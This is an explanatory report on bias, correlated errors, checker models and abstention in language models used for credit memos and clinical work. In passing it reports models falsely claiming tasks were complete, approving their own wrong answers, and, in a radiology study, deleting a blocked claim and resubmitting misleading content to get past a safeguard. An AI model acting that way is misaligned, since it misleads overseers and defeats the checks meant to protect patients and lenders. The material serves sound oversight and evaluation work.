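Order had a large effect on models that had to search, and almost none on models that received all the evidence in full. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a searching model had three actions and could open at most two documents after its first search, while the other models received five. Still, the result suggests that a bank's memo writer may pass an order test on a short file and fail it on a long one.

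The models also failed in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 trials, but it never gave the wrong answer after opening it. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. Forcing the model to open every important document might fix Opus 5's problem but would do little for GPT-5.6 Sol's.

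### The newsvendor's order

A newsvendor has to decide how many papers to buy before knowing how many people will want one, and unsold papers are worthless. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave this problem to three models for 15 rounds at a time. Each unit sold for 12 francs and cost either 3 or 9, and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The best order is the quantity that covers demand with probability

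(price − cost) / price.

This is 0.75 when a unit costs 3 francs, so the best order is 225. At a cost of 9 francs it is 0.25, and the best order is 75. People order too few at the lower cost and too many at the higher cost, as if anchoring on the average demand of about 150.

| | Cost of 3 francs | Cost of 9 francs |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| People | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
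| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

The researchers conclude that models amplify human errors, because GPT-4's excess order at the higher cost was 70% larger than people's. By the profit formula, the optimal order of 75 earns about 114 francs a round on average. People's order of 134 earns 46, and GPT-4's order of 175 loses 84.

At the lower cost, however, GPT-4 did slightly better than people. It ordered nearly the same amount in both cases, although the best order is 150 units lower at the higher cost. That looks to me more like a failure to respond to the cost than a stronger form of the human bias. The human figures also come from an experiment published in 2000, so the comparison is between two studies.

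In CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?*, Chen, one of the researchers, says GPT-4 often calculated the best order correctly in its reasoning, then changed it with "risk management" adjustments, even when every possible order made a profit. Supplying the formula improved the results but did not remove the errors. Chen recommends comparing the model's reasoning with its final answer and passing the answer through a rule-based check. For Marlow, a few lines of ordinary software could reject any limit above $600,000. Chen adds that newer models are still biased, though not always for the same reasons.

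### Biased patients and planted hints

The biasing detail may also come from someone with a stake in the answer. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had a language model play patients in 1,273 cases from medical exam questions. Some patients described their symptoms neutrally. Others believed a wrong diagnosis and stressed the details that seemed to support it, without hiding the other details. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test chose one of four answers.

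All six models did worse with the biased patients. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, no better than guessing. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the patients were more stubborn than most real ones. Marlow's application form, with its optimistic cash figure, is similar to a biased patient's account.

Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of the wrong answers matched the patient's own theory. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with three wrong options a third of random errors would match the theory anyway, and the researchers had chosen the most plausible wrong option as the theory. The fall in accuracy is better evidence because it was measured on the same cases.

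Neither warnings about bias nor less random output reliably helped. Accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points for most models when a second model, o1-mini, read the conversation and made the diagnosis. The researchers attribute the gain to separating the conversation from the diagnosis, but o1-mini was built for reasoning and may be better at exam questions. A fairer test would also have o1-mini talk to the patients itself.

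Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the biasing material instead in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*. They planted hints in questions about finance, medicine and law, such as a sentence claiming that most people prefer the wrong answer. Their self-adaptive method has the model check the prompt sentence by sentence, name the type of bias in any suspicious sentence, rewrite it, and repeat until the model finds no more bias. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 questions per setting.

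| | Finance, average | Finance, several hints together | Medicine, average | Medicine, several hints together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 61.5% | 19% | 32.3% | 0% |
| Selfhelp | 92.5% | 88% | 86.8% | 77% |
| Self-adaptive | 95.0% | 96% | 89.8% | 88% |

Lyu and colleagues report that their method also had the best average accuracy on the legal tasks. For GPT-4o, simply rewriting the prompt produces most of the gain, and the extra steps help mainly when there are several hints. With one of the Llama models, selfhelp slightly lowered accuracy in finance, while the self-adaptive method raised it.

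The planted hints were easy to target because they were separate sentences that always pointed to the wrong answer. One hint was that 70% of the questions had a particular answer. If that were true, a sensible person would take it into account. Real loan files contain many sentences like this, each of which may be a distraction or evidence.

### Sokol's claim of a new risk

Alexander Sokol, executive chairman of the risk-software company CompatibL, argues that banks should treat these biases as a separate risk. In *AI shows cognitive bias just like humans, tests show*, he calls them "a new type of risk unique to AI models" and a new form of operational risk. According to Informa Connect's *Understanding AI model behaviour* (2025), he wants validators to measure "cognitive bias risk" as rigorously as they measure market and credit risk.

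In an interview that WatersTechnology labels as sponsored content, Sokol says models pick up some biases from human writing and others from the transformer, the design behind most language models. Sokol, who has a product to sell, also says CompatibL's tools were 95% to 97% accurate before this research and that accounting for psychology brought them to a "human-like level" of reliability. Outsiders cannot check this claim yet, because the interview includes no test questions or error counts and the forthcoming paper he mentions is not easy to find.

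His proposal for measurement is still sensible. His claim of novelty is harder to accept, since banks' loan officers already show the biases that models share with people. The scale does change, however. When fifty officers have different leanings, their errors partly cancel out across a bank's loans. If one model sets the limit $200,000 too high on each of 1,000 loans and nobody corrects it, the bank lends $200 million too much. The bank can still record this as operational risk, without a new category.

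### Controls for a biased model

**Removing irrelevant cues** is easiest before they reach the model. The bank can start a new session for each file, so that earlier decisions cannot influence the next one, and use ordinary software to strip queue notes from the cover sheet. Sokol suggests breaking a question into parts that don't reveal the answer the user hopes for. The bank could first ask for the audited cash figure without mentioning the loan.

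Letting a model decide what to remove is riskier. The note about Marlow's departing customer is short, alarming and easy to mistake for a planted scare. If the model rewrites the note, the memo may lose the most important fact in the file. The officer should therefore see the original file and a list of every deletion.

Shuffling helps when the order of the documents carries no meaning. Five documents have 120 possible orders, but five runs are enough to put each document first once. The bank can then compare the recommendations from these runs and send the file to a person if the recommendations differ. If the tool uses search, shuffling the file may change little because the search engine determines what appears first. The bank would have to shuffle the search results and list the documents that the model must open.

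Asking the question in several frames takes even less effort. The model can be asked whether to approve the loan, whether to decline it, and what the reasons are on each side. Contradictory answers are a good reason to look more closely. Matching answers are only weak evidence that the decision is right, because a model that leaves the new loan out of Marlow's payments will calculate a ratio of 1.5 in every frame.

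Repeated runs measure noise, and averaging them reduces it. If b is the bias and σ the standard deviation of a single run, the mean squared error of an average of n independent runs is

b² + σ²/n.

In the version with the dentist's $5 million, the average limit was $1.1 million and the correct limit was $0.6 million, so b is $0.5 million and σ is $0.3 million. The typical error, the square root of this formula, is about $583,000 for one run and $504,000 for the average of 20. More runs cannot bring it below $500,000. Averaging may even do harm if 20 similar answers make the officer more confident. *AI biases work* (2024), which reports six experiments with 40,000 conversations, also warns that relying on consistent answers may be ineffective against bias.

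The bank should add bias tests to the test files that it reruns before and between model updates, since two current models can differ as much as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did after a wrong suggestion. Thirty files in two versions, with ten runs each, make 600 runs per bias. This costs little because software can read the recommended limits, so no person has to grade the memos. The tester should change the dentist and the numbers from time to time, in case the old ones are now in training data or the bank's own instructions. The tests will still miss any bias that nobody thought to test for.

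### How far the human analogy goes

The best argument for comparing model biases to human ones is that the comparison has produced useful tests. Psychologists' work on framing led to a test that asks GPT-4 about both admission and rejection, and a bank can use this test without knowing why the answers differ. The biases may also share causes, since models learn from human writing. *Bias by Necessity* presents theorems meant to show that any system that processes information in sequence will be biased. If that is true, controlling the order of information should help both people and models.

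Models also resemble people in some of the finer details of these biases. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models with low confidence were more susceptible to anchors, even when they were accurate. People also tend to rely more on an anchor when they are unsure. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences.

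Language models' biases also differ from people's in ways other than the reversed framing effect. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten fruitless search steps, and most of them then changed strategy less often than after a neutral record of the same length. People also persist with failing plans, and a classic explanation is that they feel responsible for having chosen them. But telling the models that somebody else had done the work made no detectable difference. Newer models are not always closer to people, either. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), GPT-4.1 reproduced people's biased choices best, while the GPT-5 family often got the pattern wrong.

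The analogy with human bias is even weaker for remedies. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) tested two instructions that reduce bias in online workers. Asking GPT-3.5 for the answer that most people would give raised the share of comparisons in which it followed a supposed majority from 52% to 96%, while reminding it of the specific bias cut the share to 26%. Yet a general warning widened GPT-4's framing gap in BiasBuster. In *CogBias*, debiasing prompts reduced bias from the position of answers but made judgment biases worse, so a remedy may not even transfer from one bias to another in the same model.

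Models also make errors that no person would make, such as overreacting to an example far more than an admissions officer might. In BiasBuster, the smaller Llama model rejected almost every student, but after the researchers added one example to the prompt, it admitted almost every student.

Another objection is that some of these effects may not be errors. The Robert Penn Warren Center at Vanderbilt University describes a philosopher's paper that takes a cautiously optimistic view of three alleged biases in language models, including anchoring. People usually mention a number for a reason, so a model that gives it some weight may be responding sensibly to how people write. This defence is more convincing for a figure in Marlow's application than for the dentist's loan.

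Researchers could test how closely biases in models resemble those in people by varying the conditions that strengthen or weaken a human bias and checking whether the bias in models changes in the same way. So far, confidence seems to affect models as it does people, but personal responsibility does not. Researchers could also train models of the same design on different text. A bias that disappears when the text changes was probably learned from it, while one that survives every change probably comes from the design. A newly discovered human bias would be a particularly good test, because models could not have been trained on descriptions of it.

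The most useful experiment for a bank would measure how well a dozen remedies with known effects on people work on several models. If the remedies that work best on people also worked best on models, the bank could choose its controls from the psychology literature. Until somebody shows that, the bank should test every remedy on its own model and loan files.

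## Using a second reader to catch errors

Some memos will contain errors however carefully a bank tests its model, so the bank will want a second reader. The loan officer already serves as one, and the bank could also give the memo to another language model, check it with ordinary software or ask a second officer to review the file. A second reader adds safety only if it is right in some of the cases that the first reader gets wrong, so even a very accurate one adds nothing if it makes exactly the same mistakes.

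### The chance that both are wrong

Suppose one reader is wrong in a share p of cases and the other in a share q. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in a share p × q. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the share is

P(both wrong) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

A correlation (ρ) of 0 means that one reader's errors have no connection with the other's. If each reader is wrong in 10% of cases and ρ is 0, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If ρ is 0.5, both are wrong in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of cases. The second reader then misses 55% of the first reader's errors instead of 10%.

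Even a small correlation between readers' errors matters when errors are rare. With ρ at 0.1, two readers who are each wrong in 10% of cases are both wrong in 1.9% of cases, about twice the rate if their errors were independent. If each is wrong in only 1% of cases, both are wrong in 0.11%, about eleven times the rate for independent errors.

Two readers' errors can be correlated even if the readers share no weakness, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each reader gets 5% of easy cases and 55% of hard cases wrong, and one case in ten is hard. Each is then wrong in 10% of cases overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong in 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of cases, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25.

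The formula gives an upper limit on the errors that comparing answers will miss. If a patient has eczema and one reader says psoriasis while the other says ringworm, both are wrong, but their disagreement flags the case. In a yes-or-no decision, two wrong answers are always the same, so the comparison misses as many errors as the formula allows. A bank should therefore compare the two readers' repayment ratios and lists of risks as well as their verdicts, since both may approve Marlow's loan for different bad reasons.

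### Clinicians and language models

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) apply this reasoning to hospitals that use a language model as a second opinion. They argue that clinicians and models fail through different mechanisms. Physicians make more errors when tired and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently, while models fabricate content and change their answers when the same information arrives in a different order. These differences could lead clinicians and models to make errors on different patients, but they don't guarantee it. Similarly, using the term "anchoring" for a bias in both doesn't show that they fail on the same patients.

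The paper is conceptual and contains no new patient data. Amoei and colleagues know of no published count of how often unaided clinicians and a fixed model are both wrong on a hospital's own cases. They illustrate the idea with a made-up audit of 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of the 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases. They are both wrong in 15, which gives a correlation of only 0.10 by the formula above. The model still catches 80 of the clinician's 95 errors, or 84%, compared with 92.5% if the errors were independent, so it would be a useful second reader.

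*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five models on 2,133 written cases. Physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists 49% of the time, and the models did so 34% to 54% of the time. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases. If physicians' errors were independent of the model's, they would have named it in 51% of those cases, their overall rate. The published percentages imply a correlation of about 0.3 between physicians' errors and the models', three times the correlation in the made-up audit.

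When both members of a pair were wrong, a physician and a model put the same wrong diagnosis first less often than two models did. Comparing a physician with a model would therefore flag more of the shared errors than comparing two models. But the models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and the collection's editors may have favoured instructive cases over ordinary ones, so a hospital can't assume that errors would be similarly correlated among its own readers.

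### An audit before the tool goes live

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap between its clinicians' errors and the model's. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The version of the model that the hospital intends to use then gets the same information. Reviewers score both against a standard fixed in advance and sort the cases by whether the clinician, the model, both or neither was wrong. The hospital reports the counts, the share of cases in which both were wrong and the correlation between their errors, separately for different kinds of patient. It then repeats the audit with clinicians who can see the model's answers, because they may stop catching errors that they would have caught alone.

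The hospital also sets its thresholds in advance. One possible rule is to reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent, with a stricter limit for cases of serious harm. If the confidence interval includes the threshold, the hospital must review more cases or restrict the tool's use.

That threshold is very hard to meet. At the error rates in the example, even a model whose errors are independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Reviewing 20,000 cases at ten minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. The ratio can also favor the pair of readers that makes more shared errors. Two readers who are each wrong 20% of the time pass easily if their errors are independent, although both are wrong in 4% of cases, while two who are each wrong 1% of the time with a correlation of 0.1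 fail badly, although both are wrong in only 0.11%. The proposal also requires the model to be accurate enough, which would exclude some poor pairs. A limit on the shared-error rate would be easier to test and closer to what matters to patients. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for that rate after 1,000 cases is 0.9% to 2.5%, so a hospital with a limit of 3% could decide at that point.

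After launch, the hospital keeps recalculating the counts on samples of real cases. It also orders a new audit after any important change to the model, because a more accurate model can be a worse second reader. Suppose an update cuts the model's errors from 75 to 40 per 1,000 cases, but the number on cases that clinicians also get wrong rises from 15 to 25. The model then catches 70 of the clinicians' 95 errors instead of 80.

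### Asking the same model again

The cheapest second reader is the model that wrote the draft. In *Flycatcher*, Steven Feldman put his brief through three rounds of AI review, and 14 invented cases remained. Experiments give little reason to expect better results when a model checks its own work.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images, then asked each model in a new session whether its answer was correct. On average, the models approved 71% of their wrong answers. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, because the model gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. These were fairly small open-weight models, and larger ones may do better.

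A narrower question worked better. The researchers had the model identify the smallest visible difference between its answer and a rival answer, then look for that difference without seeing either answer. This reversed the model's approval of 24% of the wrong answers it had accepted and 12% of the right ones. For the Marlow memo, a bank could similarly ask for Marlow's total yearly payments after the new loan and have software calculate the repayment ratio, rather than ask whether the ratio is correct.

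*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much accuracy would improve if a system kept producing answers until a checker accepted one. The improvement was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, so a model is probably better at checking Marlow's ratio than the claim that "management is experienced".

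One explanation is that models favour their own text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model it tested, and signs that models built on the Qwen family favoured one another. All six models in the medical-image experiment were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5, although they were not told which model had written each answer.

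A model acting as judge may prefer its own wrong answer because it favours its own work, or because it cannot answer the question and so fails to recognise a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge often preferred that answer too. After correcting for this, only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

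The same problem may affect the odds ratios in the medical-image experiment. A model's own errors all come from questions it answered incorrectly, while other models' errors include some on questions it could answer correctly. Rewording the memo to disguise its author might reduce favouritism, but it won't help a checker that can't answer the question correctly.

### Different models, similar errors

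A different model is usually a better checker than the same one, but coming from a different company doesn't make its errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

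Errors are strongly correlated among more recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Adjusting for the difficulty of the pairs, as measured by weaker models' errors, hardly changed the correlation among leading models. Errors were about as correlated among judges from different companies as among three Gemini models.

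The errors of weaker open-weight models were much more independent. Their correlation with the leading models' errors was only 0.07, so the weaker models seem attractive as checkers. The table shows the formula's results using the study's average figures and a first judge that is wrong 8% of the time.

| Second judge | Wrong on its own | Both wrong | First judge's errors caught | Cases in which they disagree |
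|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 4.8% | 40% | 6.5% |
| A weaker open-weight model | 34% | 3.6% | 55% | 35% |

The weaker model catches more errors, but it disagrees with the first judge five times as often, and the first judge was right in 87% of those disagreements. A loan officer who had to investigate every disagreement would soon stop taking them seriously.

Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

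n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

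All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. The published figures imply that they all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22, so disagreement would have flagged only those 22. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. However, the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 people had chosen, and some of the sentences are ambiguous, so some of these "errors" would not be errors in a credit memo.

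Switching to another type of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheaper, faster kind of judge and found that language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. People's errors seem to be more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

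### Rules and a model checker in radiology

Checks by ordinary software are arguably more independent because the software doesn't interpret the text. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how much such checks add, alone and together with a language model, in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*. They gave six models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and four open-weight models) 91 versions of 48 invented patient cases in a simulated radiology department. The models read the records with software tools, then wrote summaries, prepared material for cancer meetings or updated follow-up plans. In 43 of the versions, an outside document contained a misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

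Every model worked under three sets of safeguards. The first made only basic checks, such as enforcing access permissions. The second added 11 fixed rules, such as requiring that a cited report existed, was the current version and belonged to the right patient and examination. The third also had Gemma-4-31B, a model small enough to run in the hospital, check each entry against the records for overstated certainty, wrong dates, contradictions and omissions. If a safeguard blocked an entry, the model that wrote it could revise it up to twice.

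| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error | Blocked entries | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | | |
| Plus fixed rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| Plus fixed rules and a model checker | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

Together, the rules and the checker removed about a third of the attempts with serious errors. The effect of the rules alone could be due to chance (−2.8 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −6.1 to 0.5), while the checker's additional effect was a little clearer (−3.5 points, −6.3 to −0.7). This doesn't show that the checker is better than the rules, because it was tested only on entries that had already passed them.

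About two thirds of the blocks were false alarms. With both safeguards, there were 404 unnecessary blocks in 546 attempts. When the rules were used alone, one rule caused half of the unnecessary blocks by rejecting any status claim that the programmers had not written a check for. The false alarms did not measurably reduce the share of tasks completed correctly, because a model can revise a sentence in seconds. They would be a much greater burden if a radiologist had to deal with each one.

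The rules worked well on errors that could be clearly defined. In one case, a scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lung, and nobody had told the referring doctor. The model's summary for the scan listed a finding from the previous day's X-ray as already communicated, which could have suggested that the doctor knew about the scan. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination.

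Errors caused by misleading but properly documented statements were harder to stop. The models opened the misleading document in 83% of attempts, whether or not they went on to make a serious error, so most of these errors came after a model had read the statement and accepted it. With both safeguards, 17.4% of the attempts with misleading information still ended in a serious error. The most common serious errors overall were unsupported certainty or denial of a finding (30%) and claims that a task was complete when it was not (26%). Eminovic and colleagues don't report what share of each type the safeguards caught.

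Serious errors did not fall when a stronger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, replaced Gemma for two of the models, although the interval was wide enough to include a moderate benefit. The choice of writer mattered more than the checks. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made serious errors in 7.3% of attempts and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%.

### Which checker for which error

No study has tested all the checkers on the five errors in the original Marlow memo, so the table's entries are judgments based on how each checker works and on the evidence above.

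| Error | Same model again | Different model | Rule or database | Independent person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented supermarket contract | Sometimes, if it has to point to the page | Often, on the same condition | Yes, if the bank has a complete list of contracts | Yes, by searching the file |
| Market report that doesn't support the 6% | Sometimes | Often, if it gets the page | No, because both the report and the number exist | Yes, by reading the page |
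| Missing note about the departing customer | Rarely, if it repeats the same search | Sometimes, if it searches the file itself | Only if the rule requires a customer check | Yes, if she reads the accounts |
| Ratio that leaves out the new loan | Sometimes | Often | Yes, by recalculating | Yes, by recalculating |
| Sound ratio based on the $1.4 million | Rarely | Rarely, unless told to prefer audited figures | Yes, by comparing the figure with the accounts | Yes, if she starts from the accounts |

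For three of the five errors, the bank can write a rule or consult a database, and it should do that first because the result is the same every time and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A different model is most useful for the unsupported citation, because it can read the cited page and compare its meaning with the memo's claim. It could also list the most important risks in the file without seeing the memo, and software could then check whether the memo leaves any out.

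The independent person looks best in the table only because the entries assume that she does the work. If she reads the memo first, its figures may anchor her, and if she only skims it, her review adds nothing but a signature. There is good evidence for independent second opinions. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that combining the separate diagnoses of as few as two physicians was significantly more accurate than relying on one. Because people cost much more than software, the bank should save their time for omissions and judgments.

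### What a disagreement should trigger

When two readers disagree, one of them is probably wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In the made-up hospital audit, the clinician and the model disagree in at least 140 of 1,000 cases. The clinician is wrong in 80 of these and the model in 60, so a hospital gains little from always believing one of them. Amoei and colleagues would send these cases to a second, independent clinician. If she got 20% of the 140 wrong, 28 errors would remain, plus up to 15 that the first clinician and the model both missed. The total would be up to 43 errors, compared with 95 for the first clinician alone, and she would have read only 14% of the cases.

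Many disagreements about a credit memo can be settled without another opinion. If two readers differ about whether a contract exists, someone should look for the contract. If they differ about the repayment ratio, software should recalculate it from the audited accounts. If one reader lists a risk that the memo omits, the loan should wait until an officer finds the relevant page or explains why the risk doesn't matter. Only a difference of judgment, such as whether Marlow can replace its lost customer, needs a second officer, who should form her view before seeing the other two views.

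Asking a third model to break the tie adds little. In Hossain and colleagues' test, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than each model alone. The bank also should not let the writing model keep revising a memo until it passes the check. In the radiology study, 24% of attempts in which a safeguard had correctly blocked an entry still ended with a serious error. In some of these attempts, the model deleted the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content. The officer should therefore see the blocked version and the reason for the block as well as the final memo.

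When both readers make the same error, they don't disagree, so the bank has to estimate the rate of these errors by checking a random sample of memos that passed without objection. If an officer rechecks 200 of them against the loan files and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 150 unnoticed errors in 10,000 such memos.

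## When a system should answer, abstain or hand over

Checking every memo costs money, so it would help if the bank's model flagged the answers most likely to be wrong. The simplest flag is abstention, in which a system declines to answer because it is not confident enough. Current models abstain too rarely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, gives the best-known explanation and a scoring rule meant to make them abstain more often. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) later added tests of four leading models.

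### Why training produces errors

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The argument compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Suppose a classifier sees a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random but plausible errors, and has to label each as valid or not. Any language model can do this job if it labels a statement valid whenever its probability is above a fixed cutoff. The researchers prove that

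rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of classification errors) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid responses, E is the number of plausible errors and δ measures poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if the statements it gives a 70% probability are true about 70% of the time. For a birthday, V/E is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates. After pretraining δ is usually small too, since a model with a large δ could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities. So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones, even if every birthday in its training text is correct.

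Models make the most errors on facts that are rare in their training text. They seldom misname a country's capital, because the text repeats it so often. Under some simplifying assumptions, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of this result that did not include prompts or abstention.

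Invented references fit the theory less well. Authors, publishers and libraries usually mention a publication many times, yet models are notorious for making up titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

A finished product can avoid hallucinating despite the proof. It could answer from a database and a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. Developers also train models further after pretraining, partly to remove false statements, so the errors that remain need another explanation.

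### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could still score "I don't know" below a passable answer containing a hallucination.

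The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and state it in the question, together with these scores:

- a correct answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- an error costs t/(1 − t) points.

If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p > t, so answering is better than abstaining only when confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle value, but the formula and the later version both give 3. At t = 0 there is no penalty, and the rule becomes ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

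Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school exams use. Telling the model the penalty is newer, and is meant to let the same model guess in a quiz but hold back when an error would be serious. The researchers also want the rule added to the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if it lowers their headline score.

### How often leading models abstain

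Kalai and colleagues gave four models 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The percentages below come from the published scores, so rounding may shift some by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
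|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard cut errors in all four models, by two thirds in three of them. It also lowered the share of correct answers, so a developer who wanted to rank high on an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. When the question stated a penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score.

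Even without the safeguard, stating a penalty made the models more careful. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. The website Live in the Future gives hallucination rates for some of the newer models, which it attributes to the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, not among all questions. GPT-5.5 got 57% of questions right, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (0.86 × 43%) and declined to answer most of the remaining 6%.

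The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In the SimpleQA test, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share of wrong answers of the four models, at 28%. By Artificial Analysis's measure it would have the highest rate, about 97%, because it almost never abstained. A bank that will check every answer may prefer Gemini, but a bank that will act on unchecked answers should look at both figures. Neither test is much of a guide to performance on credit memos, because there the model has a file to read.

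### Does stating a threshold work?

The incentive argument is plausible, but the SimpleQA experiment shows only that a different scoring rule would favour a safeguard. It doesn't show that developers who adopted the rule would build models that hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold. A loan officer who asks for a memo, for example, will not specify a nine-point penalty for errors.

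A model can also respond to the wording of the rule without responding to the threshold in it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it fell by less than one percentage point.

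Without the extra line, the models abstained less often at the higher threshold. Some declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if the model's confidence stays the same. This affected up to 40% of a model's questions. A bank therefore can't infer from frequent abstention that its model is weighing the stakes.

The leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test did abstain more as the threshold rose, so Moon's result may not apply to them. But larger models can also abstain too often. In a study Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a stated threshold of only 10%. According to Moon, *I-CALM* (2026) found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to the size of the penalty for errors.

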